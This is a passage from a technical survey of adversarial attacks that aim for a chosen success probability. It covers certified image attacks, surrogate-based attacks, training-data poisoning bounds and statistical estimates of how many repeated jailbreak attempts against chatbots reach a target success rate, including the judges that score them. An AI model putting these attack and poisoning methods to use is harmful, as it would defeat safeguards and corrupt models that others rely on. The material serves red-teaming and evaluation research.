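| 50% | 1.63 | 12.65 | 9.3 | 97.2% |
| 60% | 1.86 | 12.72 | 11.1 | 95.9% |
| 70% | 2.05 | 12.80 | 11.9 | 94.7% |
| 80% | 2.18 | 12.87 | 12.4 | 93.2% |
| 90% | 2.34 | 12.95 | 14.4 | 91.2% |
| 95% | 2.65 | 13.09 | 15.9 | 90.4% |

Raising α from 50% to 95% moved the centre 63% further away but increased the total distance by only 3%, because nearly all of the perturbation is noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 13.9 before the attack clips pixels to the valid range. A higher α adds little distance here mainly because the attacker has already accepted a very large perturbation.

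The distance to the centre shows the effect of α more clearly. If every boundary were flat and the centre moved directly away from the boundary, raising α from 50% to 95% would require an extra 1.64 standard deviations, or 0.41. The actual increase was 1.02. Curved boundaries, indirect moves and the allowance for sampling error could all contribute to the difference. On ImageNet, the distance to the centre rose from 9.9 to 20.0, while the total rose from 85.9 to 88.4. The attack could certify almost every ImageNet image.

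The noise level affects the total distance much more than α does. At α = 90% on CIFAR-10, σ = 0.1 gave a total distance of 7.39, with the centre 3.96 from the original. With σ = 0.5, the total was 19.41 and the centre was only 0.43 from the original, so the noise alone came close to fooling the model nine times out of ten. An attacker who wants a small total perturbation should therefore use as little noise as their purpose allows.

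The shape of the noise also affects the total distance. Cauchy noise, which changes most pixels slightly and a few a lot, reduced the distance at α = 90% from 12.95 to 7.82, but it took more than twice as many counts.

The attacker can also remove the visible noise afterwards with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy images. The guarantee still holds if the attacker includes this step in every count, because the restoring network then acts as part of the classifier. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the total distance from 12.95 to 9.04 but roughly doubled the number of counts.

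Hong and colleagues also checked the guarantee directly by drawing 1,000 new examples from each of four certified distributions with different values of α. In each case, the share that fooled the model was at least the certified probability. Four distributions is a small sample, but the guarantee depends much less on such a test than Gubri's formula does, because the attacker has already measured success on the actual target. The certified probability is a lower bound, so the true probability will usually be higher.

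Most of the paper's other experiments used α = 10% and σ = 0.025. With a flat boundary, an α of 10% allows the centre to lie 1.28 standard deviations on the correct side, so the model can label the centre correctly and still get one noisy copy in ten wrong. To certify 10% with 50 draws at the 0.1% error level, the attacker needs 14 errors. With these settings, the attack did better than most of the 16 existing attacks against defences that detect similar queries or add random noise, but its results against adversarial training were mixed. Its success rates were often above 90%, far higher than α, because the attacker can keep drawing until one example works. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how the attack performs when a single draw has to succeed.

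### Why not check the example instead?

An attacker who can query the model can test a particular example by submitting it once. In the test with different values of α, the certificate took 9 to 16 counts of 500 or 1,000 draws for each image, or about 4,700 to 16,000 queries. If the model is deterministic, every successful draw in those counts is already an adversarial example known to work. An attacker who certifies 90% with 500 draws has more than 450 such examples.

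Hong and colleagues reply that the defender may have recorded the examples the attacker submitted, but has never seen a new draw from the certified distribution. This is true, but it helps only in the fairly narrow case where the defender can block recorded examples yet neither notices thousands of noisy copies of one image nor recognises the next copy as similar.

The guarantee is more useful when an input that succeeds once may fail the next time, as can happen with a randomised defence. It is also more useful when the attacker can't reproduce an input exactly. For example, someone who tests a printed pattern on their own copy of a camera system can't control the lighting or the angle when they use it elsewhere. The noise used when counting successes then has to resemble the real variation, so the attacker can no longer choose its distribution freely.

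### Fewer queries without a guarantee

For an attacker who wants only one working example, newer methods are much more efficient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DPAttack, which also uses only predicted labels. This fixed-budget attack changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, and searches for the best pattern of signs. It derives the first pattern from the image's mix of coarse and fine detail, which requires no queries. It then reverses the signs of whole groups of pixels, keeps the changes that bring the decision boundary closer, and stops when the perturbation is within the budget.

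Liu and colleagues compared DPAttack with the certifiable attack on ImageNet, using the earlier paper's settings and testing against three defences. Both attacks succeeded on every image. DPAttack needed 16 to 29 queries on average and the certifiable attack 603, which Liu and colleagues summarise as about 25 times fewer. DPAttack's perturbations were also 5% to 12% smaller.

This comparison used the version of the certifiable attack that starts from random pixels, because DPAttack doesn't use a pretrained network either. The version with a pretrained network is stronger. In the original experiments on the same type of model, it needed about 150 queries, had an average perturbation of about 14, and left 1% to 2% of images correctly classified. DPAttack therefore needs between five and nine times fewer queries than this version, but its average perturbation is more than twice as large.

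DPAttack's theorems concern the efficiency of its search. One shows that, under certain conditions, the first pattern agrees with the model's gradient better than a random pattern would on average. None gives a probability that an untested example will succeed, so the attacker has to verify each one. Liu and colleagues recommend their attack for finding working examples with few queries and acknowledge that the certifiable attack offers something different.

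### Guaranteed success within a fixed number of rounds

*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) proves that its attack finds an adversarial example for an unseen model within a limited number of rounds. This guarantee depends on assumptions about the attacker's surrogate, so it is not necessarily stronger than a success probability of 90% or 95%.

The attacker first asks the target to label 300 images, namely the original and those most similar to it in a larger collection, and trains a small surrogate on the answers. Each round then has three steps:

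1. The attacker finds an example that fools the surrogate within the permitted region, and submits it to the target.
2. If the target also gets it wrong, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the attacker adds the example to the training data with the target's answer and trains the surrogate again.
3. The attacker shrinks the search region, so that the next example must lie closer to the last one than the last one did to its predecessor, by a factor $c$ slightly below 1.

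The proof follows from the shrinking distance. Each new surrogate labels the previous failed example correctly and with a minimum confidence margin $m$. If its outputs can't change faster than a rate $G$, it must also be right about everything within a distance $m/G$ of that example. After enough rounds, the next example has to lie within this distance, so it can't fool the surrogate. But the attacker has assumed that an example that fools the surrogate exists in every round. The only way to avoid the contradiction is for the attack to have succeeded earlier. If ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel, the number of rounds is at most about

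$$\frac{\ln(\varepsilon G/m)}{\ln(1/c)}.$$

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the surrogate can be fooled in every round. If the target classifies every point in the region correctly, no attack on it can succeed. The argument then implies that the surrogate will eventually resist attack too, which violates the assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't establish in advance that an adversarial example exists. Either the attack eventually succeeds, or some round produces no example that fools the surrogate and the attacker has no guarantee.

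Chistyakova and Pautov argue that the assumptions can be checked in practice and that a suitable surrogate can satisfy them, but they list relaxing this one as future work. They don't report $m$ or $G$, so readers can't calculate the bound for their experiments. With their settings of ε = 0.125 and $c$ = 0.99, the bound would be about 250 rounds if $m$ were 0.1 and $G$ were 10, and about 480 if $G$ were 100. On ImageNet, the attacker had a limit of 500 queries, and labelling the first 300 images left at most 200 for the rounds.

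The attack succeeded on all 100 images in each of eight experiments, usually with smaller perturbations than its competitors. With plausible values of $m$ and $G$, though, it had to succeed well before the bound to reach 100%, and several attacks without any guarantee also reached 100%. In the ImageNet experiments where the attacker saw only labels, the largest pixel change averaged 0.153 for one target and 0.165 for the other, although the stated search region allows only 0.125. Either the experiments departed from the procedure in the theorem, or the reported changes and the limit use different scales.

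### Choosing the probability of failure in algorithmic recourse

People who want to reverse an automated decision face almost the same problem as the attacker with imprecise inputs. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know what to change to get approved. Such advice is called algorithmic recourse. Like minimum-perturbation attacks, the usual methods for producing it stop almost exactly at the decision boundary, but people rarely carry out advice exactly. An applicant advised to raise their salary by $500 may get a raise of $499.95 and still be rejected.

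In *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022) let the applicant choose the probability $r$ that the change fails because of such small deviations, so the chosen success probability is α = 1 − $r$. Checking one exact change in advance wouldn't help the applicant, because they don't control exactly what change they will end up making.

If the deviations are normal with standard deviation σ in every feature and the boundary is flat, the required ℓ2 change is

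$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{D+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\omega},$$

where $D$ is the applicant's distance from the boundary and ω is the cosine of the angle between the change and the shortest route. The margin $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the same as in the certifiable attack with a flat boundary. Along the shortest route, where ω = 1, the formula is the one from the spam-filter example, with the applicant's deviations in place of the uncertain threshold. For neural networks, the method treats the boundary as flat near the proposed change, so the resulting probability is only approximate.

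Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the method with a chosen failure rate of 35% on data about incomes (Adult), criminal defendants (COMPAS) and borrowers (Give Me Some Credit). They applied 10,000 random deviations with σ = 0.1 to every recommended change. The table compares the average failure rates with those of a standard method that seeks the smallest change.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, 35% chosen | Neural network, standard | Neural network, 35% chosen |
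|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 46% | 34% | 50% | 35% |
| COMPAS | 47% | 28% | 46% | 33% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45% | 24% | 43% | 25% |

On average, the method achieved at least the chosen success rate in all six cases. On the credit data, it exceeded that rate by about ten percentage points, so these applicants made larger changes than their chosen rate required. Meeting the rate on average does not guarantee it for each person. For the neural network on Adult, the average failure rate was 35% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so some people probably had a slightly higher failure rate than they chose.

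The changes were 1.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of the standard method, measured by the sum of absolute changes. The formula suggests that much of this was unnecessary. For logistic regression on Adult, lowering the failure rate from 46% to 34% requires moving only another 0.03 along the shortest route. With 14 features, that adds at most 0.12 to the sum of absolute changes, but the actual sum rose by 0.94, from 0.62 to 1.56. The search probably stopped well before finding the smallest change that achieves the chosen rate.

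Even so, it required smaller changes from people than protection against the worst case did. ROAR, which protects against the worst small shift in the model, had a failure rate of almost zero for logistic regression on Adult, but its recommended changes averaged 3.56. An applicant who can apply again may well prefer the 34% chance of failure to making larger changes.

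## Target success rates across many inputs and repeated attempts

An attacker who alters thousands of images may care more about the share that fool the classifier than about any single image. Someone who can send a chatbot the same request a thousand times may care only whether at least one attempt works. Both can still choose α, but for the first attacker it is the share of images that should fool the classifier, and for the second it is the probability that at least one attempt works.

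### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for a single perturbation that changes a known classifier's label for most images. Once the attacker has it, attacking a new image only takes an addition. The perturbation has to meet two conditions:

$$\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_{x}\big(f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\big)\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

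The attacker chooses both ε and α. The model is fixed and the image is random, so α is a target fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. An image counts as fooled even if the change corrects a wrong prediction.

The algorithm starts with δ = 0 and works through a sample of images:

1. Add the current δ to the next image. If the label changes, go on to the following image.
2. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra perturbation that takes the altered image to the decision boundary, and add it to δ.
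3. If δ is now larger than ε allows, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the limit.
4. After each pass through the sample, count the share of images that δ fools. Stop once this share exceeds α.

Each update can undo earlier successes, so the algorithm usually needs several passes. If no perturbation within the limit reaches α, the algorithm as written never stops, so the attacker has to cap the number of passes.

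The result isn't the smallest perturbation that reaches α, even though step 2 solves a minimum-perturbation problem for one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say they only want one that is small enough. For the same network, shuffling the images produced perturbations almost at right angles to each other. An attacker who wants a smaller perturbation could rerun the algorithm with lower limits until it no longer reaches α.

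In the main experiments, the researchers computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. They let no pixel change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Network | Fooling rate on the images used | Fooling rate on new images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% |
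| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

The rates hardly fell on new images. Overfitting is a much smaller problem here than for an attacker who counts successes on 20 networks, because one perturbation has to work on 10,000 images. When computed from only 500 images, the perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on just over 30% of new ones, so an attacker with a small sample needs to set some images aside for testing.

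The rate also applies only to the network the attacker used. The perturbation computed on GoogLeNet fooled the other five networks on 39% to 46% of images, about half its rate on GoogLeNet itself. The one computed on VGG-19 fooled the other five on 54% to 74%. An attacker who doesn't know the defender's network therefore has to average the success rate over possible networks as well as images.

Retraining the network gave only limited protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. To make each perturbed image, they kept the direction of a universal perturbation fixed and scaled it by the smallest factor that fooled the network on that image. This factor is Gubri's intensity λ for a fully known model. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images.

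### Skipping the hardest inputs

An attacker who can alter each input separately can reach a target rate with less perturbation by leaving the most difficult inputs alone. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) define target-error robustness as the smallest average perturbation, over all inputs, that raises the error rate to a chosen level.

Suppose five equally common inputs lie at distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 from the nearest error. To reach an error rate of 80%, the attacker alters the three inputs at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the average over all five is 1.2. Reaching 100% raises the average to 3.2, because the last input alone needs a perturbation of 10. In general, if ℓ is the distance within which a share α of inputs can be made to fail, the minimum average is

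$$\alpha\,\ell-\int_0^{\ell}\mathrm{ASR}(z)\,dz,$$

where ASR(z) is the attack success rate with a budget of $z$, assuming an ideal attack. In the example this is 0.8 × 3 − (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6), or 1.2.

This is closer to Gubri's objective than the universal perturbation is, because the attacker fixes the success rate and minimises the perturbation size. However, it describes an ideal case in which the attacker knows the exact distances. For a neural network, the attacker only has upper bounds on them and might skip an input that was actually easy to attack.

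### Setting the frequency of every class

A high fooling rate can make an attack easier to notice. In the experiments on universal perturbations, the classifier assigned most of the altered images to a few "dominant" classes. A defender who knows roughly how often each class should occur could notice the change without examining any single image.

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, let the attacker choose the frequency of every class in the classifier's output. The attack picks a target class for each input at random and then uses an ordinary targeted attack to reach it. The probabilities come from a table $T$, in which $t_{ij}$ is the chance of moving an input from class $i$ to class $j$. If $p$ lists the original class frequencies and $\tilde p$ the desired ones, the table must satisfy

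$$p\,T=\tilde p, \qquad \sum_j t_{ij}=1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Many tables usually satisfy the constraints. The attacker looks for one that minimises the sum of the entries $t_{ii}$, because $t_{ii}$ is the chance that an input from class $i$ stays in that class. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, solves this problem.

Suppose three classes are equally common and the attacker wants classes 1, 2 and 3 to have output frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%. One solution moves 65% of class 1 to class 2 and the rest to class 3. It moves 75% of class 2 to class 1 and the rest to class 3. It also moves 75% of class 3 to class 1 and the rest to class 2. Every input changes class, and the outputs have the desired frequencies.

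Some choices of frequency make a success rate of 100% impossible. If the attacker wants class 1 to make up 80% of the output, moving every input from the other two classes supplies only 67%. The remaining 13 percentage points must come from inputs already in class 1, which are not fooled, so at most 87% of inputs can be fooled.

Some inputs also cannot reach every class within the size limit. For those inputs, the attack chooses among the classes they can reach, in proportion to the entries in the table, which shifts the frequencies away from the target. Vadillo and colleagues compared four ways of building the table. One ignores this problem, and the other three use a sample of inputs to estimate which moves between classes are possible.

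The researchers tested these methods on a network that recognises ten spoken commands and has two other classes, for silence and unknown words. They drew 100 sets of target frequencies at random. For each set, they built the tables from 6,000 recordings and tested them on 6,000 others. Except at the lower size limits, the three informed methods missed the target frequencies by less than three percentage points on average, and by less than nine for the worst class. The researchers call this a very high similarity, but with twelve classes the average frequency is only 8.3%, so an error of three points is fairly large.

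The most accurate method also fooled the fewest inputs. At a size limit of 0.05, one of the higher limits tested, it succeeded on 79.7% of recordings, while the other three methods reached about 87%, close to the highest rate any attack of that size could achieve. Vadillo and colleagues maximise the overall success rate and do not let the attacker choose it. An attacker could require a rate of at least α by adding a constraint to the linear program that at most 1 − α of inputs stay in their own class.

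### Changing the training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the defender's training data instead of the input. The size of the attack is the number of training examples the attacker replaces. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a result for this case with a chosen success probability.

Suppose the defender trains on $m$ independently drawn examples with a deterministic algorithm, and the attacker wants the resulting model to misclassify one particular input. Before any attack, this happens with probability $p_0$, because some unlucky training sets produce a model that gets the input wrong. The theorem says that for any α below 1 there is an attack that raises this probability to at least α by replacing no more than

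$$\sqrt{m\,\ln\frac{1}{p_0\,(1-\alpha)}}$$

examples. All the replacements have correct labels. The probability is an average over possible training sets for the one chosen input, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model gets most other inputs wrong.

With 10,000 training examples and $p_0$ = 1%, the limits are as follows.

| α | Examples replaced, at most | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
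| 50% | 230 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 262 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 303 | 3.0% |
| 99.9% | 339 | 3.4% |

A high α adds little to the number of replacements. The share of examples replaced also falls as the training set grows, because the upper limit on replacements rises only with the square root of the set's size, $m$. With a million examples, α = 99% requires at most 3,034 replacements, or 0.3% of the set.

The proof relies on concentration of measure. The training sets that would make the model misclassify the chosen input have a total probability of only 1%, but when a training set consists of many independent examples, almost every possible training set differs from one of these in relatively few places. The attacker looks at the actual training set, finds a nearby one that causes the misclassification, and swaps the examples that differ. If there isn't one within the limit, the attacker does nothing.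 The attacker therefore knows whether the attack will work after seeing the data, and α is the chance of success before then.

An attacker who can make more replacements in some training sets than in others can guarantee success. By the theorem, the average number of replacements is then at most $\sqrt{m\ln(1/p_0)}$, or 215 in the example. This is fewer than the 262 allowed for 90% success with a fixed limit, because most training sets need fewer replacements than the worst ones.

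These figures are upper limits that hold for every deterministic learning algorithm, and a particular algorithm may be much easier to attack. The theorem proves only that a bad training set exists. Finding one could take far too long, since sampling at random near the original will rarely produce one. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds one in time polynomial in $m$, $1/p_0$ and $1/(1-\alpha)$. It goes through the examples in order and decides whether to replace each one before seeing the next. The number of replacements is the same up to a constant factor, but the paper doesn't give the constant, so the figures in the table don't apply to this algorithm. The attacker also has to train a model on each candidate training set to check whether it is bad, and a polynomial running time could still mean a great many training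 runs.

Some defences against poisoning also have proofs. Etesami and colleagues explain that these proofs do not contradict the attack, because the defences limit the model's overall error or the error in estimating a distribution. The attack only has to change the answer for one input, so it can succeed while the overall error stays low.

### How many attempts a chosen probability takes

An attacker who sends a chatbot the same request repeatedly pays in attempts instead of a larger perturbation. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability θ, the number needed for a chosen α is

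$$N=\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-\theta)},$$

rounded up. With θ = 1%, this gives 230 attempts for α = 90% and 459 for 99%. Whatever θ is, going from 90% to 99% only doubles the number before rounding.

That holds for one request with a known θ. Across a set of requests, θ usually varies a great deal, and the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, here called $a$ and $b$, and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. The expected share of requests that succeed at least once in $N$ attempts is then approximately

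$$1-C\,N^{-a}, \qquad C=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

The exponent $a$ describes how many requests have a θ close to zero. The smaller it is, the more of these there are and the more slowly the remaining failures disappear. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small exponent makes the rate rise quickly and keeps the required number of attempts modest. Their own formula implies the reverse.)

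The table uses $a$ = 0.4 and $b$ = 4, which the researchers chose for their simulations and which give a mean θ of 9.1%. The middle column shows how many attempts an attacker would need if every request had this θ.

| Chosen α | Attempts if θ is 9.1% for every request | Attempts if θ varies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 18 |
| 90% | 25 | about 1,170 |
| 95% | 32 | about 6,600 |
| 99% | 49 | about 371,000 |

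The average θ is therefore a reasonable approximation for α = 50% but useless for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the number of attempts by $10^{1/a}$, or 316, instead of doubling it as the average θ would imply.

The attacker can use the same model to decide when to give up. After $n$ failures on a request, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is $a/(a+b+n)$. In the example, this chance falls from 9.1% on the first attempt to 0.4% after 100 failures. If the attacker never abandons a request, the average number of attempts until the first success is infinite when $a$ is 1 or less. Ten of the twelve values of $a$ that Feng and colleagues estimated from real data were below 1.

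### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring the success rate over 1,000 attempts is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a method, called SABER, to predict it from fewer. They first estimate $a$ and $b$ from the number of successes on each request. The best version of the method then keeps the success rate measured after $n$ attempts and uses only the exponent to extend it:

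$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=1-\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and $a$ = 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

They tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with three attacks, two language models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges of success. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates. They then drew 100 of these attempts per request, predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts, and repeated this five times.

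The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve errors in its results table.) A simpler method, which treats the observed share of successes on each request as its true θ, was off by 12.04 points. It did worse because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed, although a request with θ = 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

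The average error was 1.66 points, but when success rates are high, even a small error can be large relative to the share of attacks that fail. In the worst case, SABER predicted a success rate of 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%, so it overestimated the share of failed attacks by about half. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve cases and too high in two, so a developer who relied on them would tend to underestimate the risk.

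Feng and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to predict, from 200 attempts per request, how many attempts a target success rate of 95% would require, and they report three cases.

| Combination | Predicted attempts | Actual attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First attack, Llama-3.1-8B | 466 | 484 |
| Second attack, Llama-3.1-8B | 382 | 320 |
| Second attack, GPT-4.1-mini | 197 | 223 |

Of these tests, this one comes closest to checking α directly for repeated attempts, and errors of 4% to 19% are encouraging. But all three answers lie within two and a half times the number of attempts already made, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of a prediction such as 371,000, which would depend on how θ behaves extremely close to zero.

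The model may be unreliable there. The beta distribution passed the researchers' statistical tests in nine of the twelve combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. In the poor fits, too many requests almost never or almost always succeeded. Some requests may also be impossible, and if 5% are, no number of attempts reaches α = 99%. A hundred attempts can't show that a request is impossible, because even if they all fail, its θ could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

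Adding requests seems to help more than adding attempts per request, at least up to a point. In simulations with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of $a$ was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. The estimates apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced them. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive frontier models, so it isn't clear what exponents those would have.

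### When attempts aren't independent

Both formulas assume that each attempt is a fresh draw with the same θ. Nguyen and colleagues note that this assumption may not hold for attacks that adapt to earlier answers. Such an attack may improve as it goes, in which case the formula overstates the number of attempts needed. A defender who blocks users after repeated refusals has the opposite effect, since an attacker may be blocked before the hundredth attempt.

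The assumption fails completely when the only randomness is in the attacker's knowledge. In the spam-filter example, sending an email prepared for α = 60% to the same filter five times is no better than sending it once. But if the attacker sends it to five companies with independently chosen filters, the chance that at least one lets it through is 99%. An attacker who needs only one success among the five can therefore lower the score by 2.3 points instead of the 4.3 needed for a 99% chance against a single filter.

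### What the judge counts

With an image classifier, anyone can see whether the label is wrong. With a chatbot, someone has to decide whether a response really does what the harmful request asked, and researchers usually leave this to another model. If the true success rate is $r$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

$$t\,r+f\,(1-r),$$

where $t$ is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures for the first system, against 90% and 30% for the second.

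Repeated attempts make false positives much worse. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 1% of failed responses, independently each time. After 100 attempts, it would have approved at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never complied. These errors would also hide a ceiling on the success rate, since every impossible request would appear to have a θ of 1%.

SABER predicts the judge's verdicts, so its accuracy doesn't show how often the model's responses were actually harmful. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. This difference is nearly six times SABER's average error.

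Nguyen and colleagues found far larger disagreements when they compared three judges on 50 requests and three small models. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% with a judge that only looks for phrases typical of refusals, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that follows detailed scoring instructions. It ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read one model's 50 responses and found that 31 merely restated the request.

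They also collected 100 responses from Llama 2-7B to each of the 50 requests in their original wording. Under the three judges, 100%, 80% and 50% of requests had at least one success. One author read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. With a single response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judges, so repetition probably does increase success, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

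### Rates from different set-ups

Two success rates aren't comparable if they count different things, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% for its own attack, using the best of 392 responses per request, and 31% for an established attack, using a single response. These figures don't establish which attack is better, because an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

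Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can also depend on the number of attempts. In Feng and colleagues' study, one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a higher success rate than another on the first attempt, but a lower one by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, its rate was 75% and the other attack's was 93%. Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal when they changed the set-up for two attacks on one model. When the first attack could generate up to 25 responses per request and the second only one, the first had a success rate of 64% and the second 32%. When both could generate up to five, the first attack's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could make, so the number of responses may not explain all of the difference.

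Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's responses are. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature. Many requests that had almost no chance of success at low temperatures had a small chance at higher ones, while others became less likely to succeed.

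A 20% success rate after one attempt can lead to very different rates after 49. At one extreme, a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 20%. At the other, every request has a θ of 20%, and the rate rises above 99.99%. An attacker who knows only the single-attempt success rate therefore can't work out how many attempts a chosen α requires.

The choice of requests also affects the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a large jailbreak study and checked them against OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests may mostly show that the model was right to answer them.

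Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of success rate against number of attempts, together with the judge and the limits on each attack. An attacker or a developer could then read off the number of attempts needed for any α within the measured range, without assuming a distribution for θ.

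## Comparison with fixed-budget and minimum-perturbation attacks

The three kinds of attack differ in what the attacker sets in advance, and therefore in what can go wrong.

| | Fixed budget | Minimum perturbation | Chosen success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sets | the largest permitted change, ε | nothing, but the attack must fool one given model | the success probability, α |
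| What varies between inputs | whether the attack succeeds | the size of the change | the size of the change |
| What the attacker must know | a model to attack and an acceptable size | a model to attack | how likely each possible model is, or the distribution of the noise |
| What can go wrong | the budget is too small for some inputs and wasteful for others | there is no margin if the real model differs | the beliefs are wrong, or no change reaches α |

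Suppose an attacker has two spam emails, scoring 7 and 5.5, and again believes that the filter's threshold is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Lowering each score by a fixed budget of 2.5 gives success probabilities of 69% and 98%. A minimum-perturbation attack on a surrogate filter with a threshold of 5 lowers the scores by 2 and 0.5, which gives each email a 50% chance of success. To reach a chosen success probability of α = 90% for each email, the attacker must lower the scores by 3.28 and 1.78.

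If the mean threshold is really 4, the fixed-budget emails get through 31% and 84% of the time, and those designed to succeed 90% of the time get through 61% of the time. Both attackers do worse than they would against the expected filters, but only the attacker aiming for 90% relied on a belief about the threshold, and the success probability based on it was wrong.

### The operating characteristic

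A curve showing the attack success rate at every perturbation size connects the three objectives. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) calls this curve the operating characteristic. Most studies of transfer report the success rate at only a few perturbation sizes.

On a curve of success rate against perturbation size, a fixed-budget attacker chooses the size ε and reads off the success rate, while an attacker who chooses the success probability α reads off the size needed to reach it. A minimum-perturbation attack supplies the data for the whole curve by finding the smallest distance at which the model errs on each of $n$ inputs. The curve rises by $1/n$ at each of these distances.

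With several inputs, though, that last reading gives one common budget, which reaches α with a larger total reduction than necessary. In the example with two emails, a common budget of 2.87 gives success probabilities of 81% and 99%, an average of 90%, with a total reduction of 5.75. Preparing each email separately for 90% requires a total reduction of only 5.06.

Maho and colleagues compared these curves for 48 ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs that all 48 classified correctly. They measured distortion as the Euclidean length of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, so a distortion of 1 means that pixel values typically change by one level on the scale from 0 to 255. Against one target, an attacker with full access reached a 50% success rate at a distortion of 0.19. A query attack, in which the attacker could only submit images and see the labels,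 needed 9.7, about 50 times as much. An attacker who picked a surrogate model at random had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the query attack.

To compare surrogates, the researchers used a score based on the average distortion $\bar d$ over the images:

$$\frac{\bar d_{\text{query}}-\bar d_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar d_{\text{query}}-\bar d_{\text{full access}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the transfer attack is as good as an attack with full access, and 0 means it is only as good as the query attack. The table gives the scores for the best of three transfer methods.

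| How the attacker picks surrogates | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| By attack success rate | −0.21 | 0.53 |
| By similarity to the target (200 queries) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| By the distortion needed on the attacker's other models | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| By similarity and distortion together | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |

With one surrogate, picking it by attack success rate was slightly worse than picking it at random. Maho and colleagues give a general reason to distrust the success rate, which likely explains this result. Fooling a robust surrogate takes a large perturbation, which will also fool most weaker models even if its direction is poor. The success rate is then high even though the attacker has changed the image far more than necessary.

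Most of the improvement came from testing the perturbation on the attacker's other models, which required no queries to the target. An attacker needs several such models anyway to estimate a success probability.

The study favored transfer attacks by assuming that, for each image, the attacker knew exactly how far to go along the surrogate's direction to fool the target. In practice, the attacker would need a few queries to find this distance. Without any, they would have to choose the intensity in advance and add a margin, which is the problem Gubri set out to solve. The study therefore compares directions, and a transfer attack without queries would score worse. The query attacks of 2023 are also no longer the state of the art, so the results might differ today.

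### Dividing a limited total

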